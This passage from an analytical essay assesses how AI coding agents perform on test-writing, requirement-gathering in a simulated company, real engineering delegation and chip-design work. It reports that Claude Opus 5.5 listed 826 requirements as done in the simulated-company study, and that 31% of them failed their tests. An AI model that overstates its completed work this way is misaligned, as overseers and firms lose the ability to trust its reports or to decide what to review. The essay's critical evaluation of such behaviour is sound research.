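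These percentages probably understate how well the tests would catch ordinary bugs. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the faults narrow, and 73% of them make exactly one reference test fail, out of a typical 679. A careless programming error usually makes more tests fail. The scoring also favours the reference suites, which a coding agent wrote by extending the projects' own tests. The researchers kept a fault only if a particular reference test caught it, so those suites automatically score 100%. An equally thorough suite by a different tester would probably miss some faults, so we can't judge from the 55.5% score how Opus 5 compares with a professional.

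Even so, weak tests make long jobs more likely to fail. A 100-step job with a 1% error rate per step has a 64% chance of success if checks repair 55.5% of errors, compared with 90% if they repair nine in ten.

### Tests that are too strict

Tests can also reject correct work. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents received a specification and one correct program, and had to write checks that would accept any program meeting the specification and reject the rest. None of the four agents managed this on more than 63% of the tasks. Their checks tended to require behaviour specific to the example program, so they rejected other programs that met the specification. People make this mistake too. The pyreverse maintainers wrote tests that required a function name that wasn't in the issue.

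A clearer statement of the intended behaviour helps agents write better tests. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) compared an ordinary agent with one that worked from explicit rules for how the code should behave. Both wrote valid test suites on more than 94% of first attempts, but the agent with the rules was better at finding real bugs. Egashira and colleagues found that a detailed specification is not enough, and that longer ones can be harder to work from. Sol in particular caught a smaller share of the faults when the specification had more sections.

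### Finding out what to build

Engineers often start without a full specification, because the requirements are spread across colleagues' memories, old tickets and documents that contradict each other. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who each have a particular responsibility and limited knowledge. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real project. An agent starts with a brief handoff and has to find out the rest, resolve conflicting information, write the code and report what it has finished. Hidden tests then grade the result.

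KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that the handoff is a little over 200 words long and that the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours for a task whose reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for the requested behaviour and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9%, but Claude Opus 5.5 completed only seven of the 101 assignments and GPT-6 Astra only eight. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned about 2% of the requirements they held.

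Xuan then gave two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, to almost 79%, so missing information had caused a good part of its failures. Yet it still completed eight assignments. The other model, Seed Evolving, also passed about 16 points more tests without completing any more assignments. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, and with a fifth of the tests still failing on average, most assignments will have at least one failure. (With a count as low as eight, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the experiment can't rule out a modest improvement.)

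Opus 5.5 sent on average 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never asked again. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent already had but did not implement correctly. In 49 runs, it stopped while part of the assignment was still unfinished.

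Opus 5.5's reports were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it listed as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. An engineering firm could not use such a report to decide what to review.

The evidence from the simulated company is limited because a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues. Real people might volunteer more information or answer less patiently. The detailed analysis covers only Opus 5.5, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified its behaviour.

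The hidden tests could also partly explain the low completion rate. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026), which studied a different benchmark before SWE-CoWork appeared, found that 25 of that benchmark's 98 tasks had tests that depended on a name or file path which the instructions didn't state and the agent couldn't infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. If SWE-CoWork's "complete" requirements also left out such details, some assignments would have been impossible to finish.

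That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a study with a different grading method also found a large gap between partial and complete work. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Lv (2026) gave agents 43 product requirement documents for established business software and graded the results against 750 points that experts had audited. The grades matched the experts' consensus 95.2% of the time. Most of the 11 combinations of model and harness scored between 52 and 78, but the best delivered everything for only six of the 43 documents (14%). The main problems were unfinished work and missing connections between components. Lv used this diagnosis to improve the harness, which raised the same model's average score from 59.4 to 63.0.

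Opus 5.5 can usually find the right colleague, and both it and GPT-6 Astra can write most of the code. But in these studies they lack a reliable way to track many requirements until each one is finished and tested. A better harness could keep a list of requirements for them, but somebody would still have to decide when each item is done, and Opus 5.5 misjudged nearly a third of them.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

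Some tasks have no hidden test, and only an expert can judge the result. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design may be competent without being worth the time and money to build. The rising ratings are therefore evidence of progress, but the staff's verdict suggests that METR could not yet rely on models to decide what to measure.

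In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two years earlier, McLaughlin had used grading philosophy essays as an example of work for which nobody could supply good feedback. The result is consistent with that concern but doesn't establish that missing feedback is the cause.

### Is the gap growing?

Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. RLVR gives a reason to expect a gap between these tasks and verifiable ones, because labs can produce large amounts of practice wherever a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify, in which case the gap would be growing. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks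 from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original set. The greater difficulty of the employees' tasks could explain part of that difference, and people disagree about how to interpret it.

The best reply is that low scores on open-ended work show a gap between it and checkable work, but not that the gap is growing. On METR's evaluation-design task, models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in about a year. Time horizons on checkable tasks also grew quickly, but they are measured in hours, which nobody can convert into ratings like these, so we can't tell which improved faster. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's measurements, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

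Better checks may also extend training to open-ended work. Egashira and colleagues created roughly 12,000 faulty programs to measure how well a test suite catches faults. A lab could reward a model for catching such faults, just as it now rewards a model for passing tests. Models may already learn some of this indirectly, since the model that Mehta and colleagues trained against hidden tests checked its own work more thoroughly in their published examples. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that labs can also train models directly on open-ended requests, at least in conversation.

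This reply is convincing for test-writing and for keeping track of requirements, where a researcher can know the right answer and hide it from the model. It is weaker for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to see evidence that a choice was good, and nobody finds out how the rejected proposal would have turned out. People also still have to invent the new checks. Models attempted something similar in METR's evaluation-design task, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

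## Studies of real engineering work

Open-source maintainers, software companies and chip designers have all recorded what happened when AI did work that somebody needed, where much of the context was not written down. But people choose which jobs to give a model, and outsiders seldom know how much similar work its training included.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into "main" adds it to the official version. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to merge, to review changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact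 that maintainers also reject some fixes written by people.

If that proportion held for a model that scores 70% on the benchmark, maintainers would accept its changes on about 35% of the tasks. This figure would apply only to first drafts, because the agents never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors can normally revise a change after review.

A maintainer's approval is a new kind of success criterion for a model trained mostly to pass tests. Models that are good at passing tests evidently meet it only some of the time, and the reviews don't show how much of that success came from reasoning training.

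### Experienced developers with and without AI

Even when AI writes code that a maintainer would accept, it may not save developers time. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI, which in early 2025 mostly meant Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but even after finishing, they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

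The trial is weak evidence against generalisation. Even when a model can do a task, an engineer who knows the code well may finish sooner without it, because using the model means writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result. The trial is more useful as a warning about other field evidence, since experienced engineers misjudged even whether the model made their own work faster or slower.

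Newer models seem to have reversed the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up whose data suggest that recent models materially speed developers up. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed that work up.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would save two of the ten hours, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the study to avoid the risk of doing them by hand, the study measures no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

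Many developers also run several agents at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. For example, a developer might start agents on three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and finish all three 90 minutes later. Timed separately, each task took 50% longer than it would have by hand, even though the developer finished all the work in half the time.

### Jobs that OpenAI's researchers delegate

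Much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation is engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and repairing the systems they depend on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measures whether its coding agents succeed at these jobs. The company groups the jobs by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier then judges whether the agent succeeded, and the company excludes jobs with uncertain outcomes.

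OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report followed in November, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a job without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter jobs and nearly tripled for the longer ones. The models improved over those months, but researchers may also have changed what they delegated, and OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

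A change in which jobs people delegate could produce the whole rise. Suppose agents finish 70% of monitoring jobs and 10% of difficult coding jobs, and neither figure changes all year. If monitoring makes up 20% of the delegated jobs in March and difficult coding the rest, the overall success rate is 22%. If monitoring makes up 60% in October, the rate is 46%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of job.

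A shift that large seems unlikely, and some evidence points the other way. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which should have lowered the success rate. But it also reported a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, which could have raised the rate. The company could settle the question by giving March's model a sample of October's jobs, with the same files and instructions.

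Leaving out uncertain outcomes can matter as much as delegation. If 30 of 100 jobs had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, there would be about 32 known successes, and the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the agents it judges. In a simulated company, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 misreported nearly a third of the requirements it listed as done. A judge that relied on such reports would count many failures as successes.

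### Watching a training run and writing serving code

Success rates also depended heavily on the kind of job. EconoTimes reported that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention at an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of jobs that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

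The description of *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) wrongly converts this last figure into a failure rate of 75%. The other 75% includes jobs that an agent finished after a person stepped in. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs involved at least one such intervention.

The gap between 79% and 25% has several possible explanations. A monitoring agent gets a steady stream of measurements and can often leave the repair to somebody else, while serving code has to be fast as well as correct and has to work with a lot of other software. The gap would therefore fit the difficulty models had in SimuVerity with making correct parts work together. But nobody assigned comparable jobs to the two groups, so the jobs may also differ in length, and researchers may hand over routine monitoring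 while saving their hardest problems for serving code.

Success rates fell more slowly with job length than Ord's constant failure rate would predict. If jobs in the longer group take about twice as long as those in the shorter one, a constant failure rate would have given a success rate of 0.46² = 21% in October, but OpenAI estimated 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the estimate was 13%. One possible reason is that researchers delegate only the long jobs that suit an agent. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on a long job picked at random.

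Results on real engineering work are still far below what benchmarks might suggest. The best public models have a 50% time horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues built, while OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour jobs. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take the newcomers in METR's study much longer. Even so, a benchmark horizon clearly cannot be used to judge how long a job an engineer can hand over without supervising it.

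### What researchers stopped asking and what they still decide

One of OpenAI's measurements doesn't depend on a classifier. In its September report, OpenAI found that the number of posts had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. Better infrastructure could have contributed, but the researchers have probably found help elsewhere.

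This is good evidence that agents can diagnose faults in systems that few people outside the company have seen. It is weaker evidence of transfer from other fields, because OpenAI could have trained its agents on records of this kind of work.

Researchers value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. METR's trial is a reason to be careful with such answers, although how many colleagues people would give up is a more demanding question than whether they feel faster.

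The people OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced in the September data. So people were still deciding what to work on, and the success rates mostly measure how well agents did jobs that a person had already chosen and defined.

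Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's index weights each task by how long it would take a person and, as The Rundown AI points out, relies partly on ratings by Claude. Both companies report a large rise during 2026, but their figures of 26% and 46% are not interchangeable because they measure different things.

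### More code, fewer extra releases

Other researchers have measured how much work developers produce, without judging individual tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

The stable share of reverted changes is evidence that the extra output wasn't just broken code. But the developers had been ordered to double their output, which makes the doubling hard to interpret. They could have produced more pull requests by splitting large changes into small ones, or by doing minor jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The share of reverted changes also doesn't capture code that works but is awkward to maintain, which teams often keep and repair later.

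Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

The numbers are consistent with most of the extra code being useful. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a rise of 180%. Suppose also that every line the model writes is as good as a person's. Deciding what to build, reviewing it and dealing with users still take as long as before, so the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 77% of what it was, and the team can make only 30% more releases.

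Output is therefore weak evidence about generalisation. It can rise because a model does many familiar tasks quickly, even if it never succeeds at a new one. It can also stay flat when the model handles unfamiliar tasks well, if reviewers can't keep up or nobody wants more software. Measures of activity are even weaker evidence. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, but that figure includes the hours agents ran without making progress.

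To learn about transfer from such studies, researchers would have to sort the tasks by how familiar the model was with them and see which kinds accounted for the extra output. Company records rarely contain the information needed to do this.

### Rewriting circuits for AMD

The best-documented case outside ordinary software comes from chip design. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described changes that its models had proposed to circuits in its own chip, Jalapeño, and in processors made by AMD. Engineers judge such changes by power, performance and area (PPA). Smaller circuits leave room for more circuits on the same chip, and circuits that use less power produce less heat.

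OpenAI began with Jalapeño, a chip that runs trained models. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives two examples. AI models redesigned a multiplier so that it took up about 15% less area and took one clock cycle instead of two. They also cut the area of an adder by about 15% without changing its two-cycle timing. OpenAI estimates that the AI-proposed changes together reduced the logic area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by about 10%. Tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

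In the AMD work, OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog for blocks of a flagship graphics processor that engineers had already optimised heavily. SystemVerilog is code that describes a digital circuit before software turns it into a layout. Some designs improved by up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA). AMD also confirmed gains of a few percent in blocks of its next flagship CPU. It put some of the graphics changes into a chip design that it recently sent for manufacture, and added others to its production files for later versions.

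The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies the 14% to the whole processor, but in 凤凰网's account it is the best result for particular blocks. If a block occupies a tenth of a chip and shrinks by 14%, the chip shrinks by 1.4%. That can still be worth a lot on a chip that sells in large numbers.

#### What was new to the models

AMD's circuits are presumably confidential, so the specific designs were probably new, but digital circuits in general were familiar. Textbooks on adders and multipliers are old and widely available, and digital hardware was already among o1's best fields in EngDesign. The case provides no evidence about analog circuits, where models did worst.

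Reasoning training can't fully explain the Jalapeño gains either. OpenAI started using GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on the chip in early 2025. According to 凤凰网, even that model found room for improvement in the results of the usual design process.

Labs are also starting to train models specifically for chip design. In October, OpenAI and Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, announced a plan to build a specialised model that operates such software (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Future successes in chip design will therefore be even weaker evidence of transfer from other fields.

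#### What people supplied and how they checked it

People gave the models a working circuit and a measurable goal, which was to find another circuit that did the same job with less area or power. The models did not have to find out what the processor was for or which of its functions customers needed. Software can check most of the result, using simulation and formal methods to compare how the old and new circuits behave, and design tools to estimate the area, speed and power of each.

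Engineers who have a reliable check can keep only the proposals that work, so the gains reflect pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) rather than pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt succeeds). AMD's results would be much stronger evidence of dependable design skill if nearly every proposal had worked.

Even so, the final checks were unusually demanding. A mistake in a manufactured chip is expensive and hard to repair, so AMD's decision to send some of the changes for manufacture is stronger evidence than a passed benchmark test. But for the graphics processor, the 14% most likely comes from design software, because a chip that has only just gone to manufacture can't have been measured yet. Jalapeño is already past that stage.

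The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's estimate that the work on AMD's graphics processor fitted about a year of normal progress into less than five months. No second team worked on the same blocks without AI, and we don't know how much effort a normal year would have included. Both companies also gain from a good result, since OpenAI sells the models and AMD sells the chips.

The case fits the earlier finding that testing and revising carry over to engineering fields where the model can measure its results. It is also compatible with Claude Opus 4.8's low score on SimuVerity, which required designing whole systems, because a model can be very good at improving a circuit and still be unreliable at deciding how a battery, a motor and a controller should fit together.

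### Real goals, unknown practice

Field data capture failures that a hidden test would miss. A benchmark's author has to write down everything that counts towards success, but a maintainer can reject a change for an unwritten reason, and OpenAI's researchers can step in when an agent has misunderstood what they wanted. Field data also record how much steering a job needed, which most benchmarks can't measure because nobody is there to help. However, the number of interventions gives only a rough idea of the work left to people, because an intervention could be anything from a one-word answer to a complete change of plan.

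Researchers lose most experimental controls when they study real work. METR can give two models the same task, but OpenAI's March and October models worked on different jobs, and the people using them had gained seven months' experience with agents in between. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the jobs and the code are private.

A model can't have trained on a fault that has just appeared in a private system, though it may have trained on similar ones. Studies in which a lab tests its own agents on its own work are the hardest to interpret, because the same company controls the jobs, the training and the published figures. The published success rates also cover only jobs of up to eight hours, so they don't show whether agents can complete the much longer jobs that benchmarks now include.

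An engineering firm that uses a model it didn't train could avoid several of these problems. It could draw jobs at random from its queue before anyone decides whether they suit an agent, give half to agents and half to engineers, and have colleagues review the results without knowing who did the work. That would measure how useful the agent is on the firm's own jobs, including those nobody would have thought to delegate. The firm would still have to ask the lab whether the agent had practised similar jobs in training.
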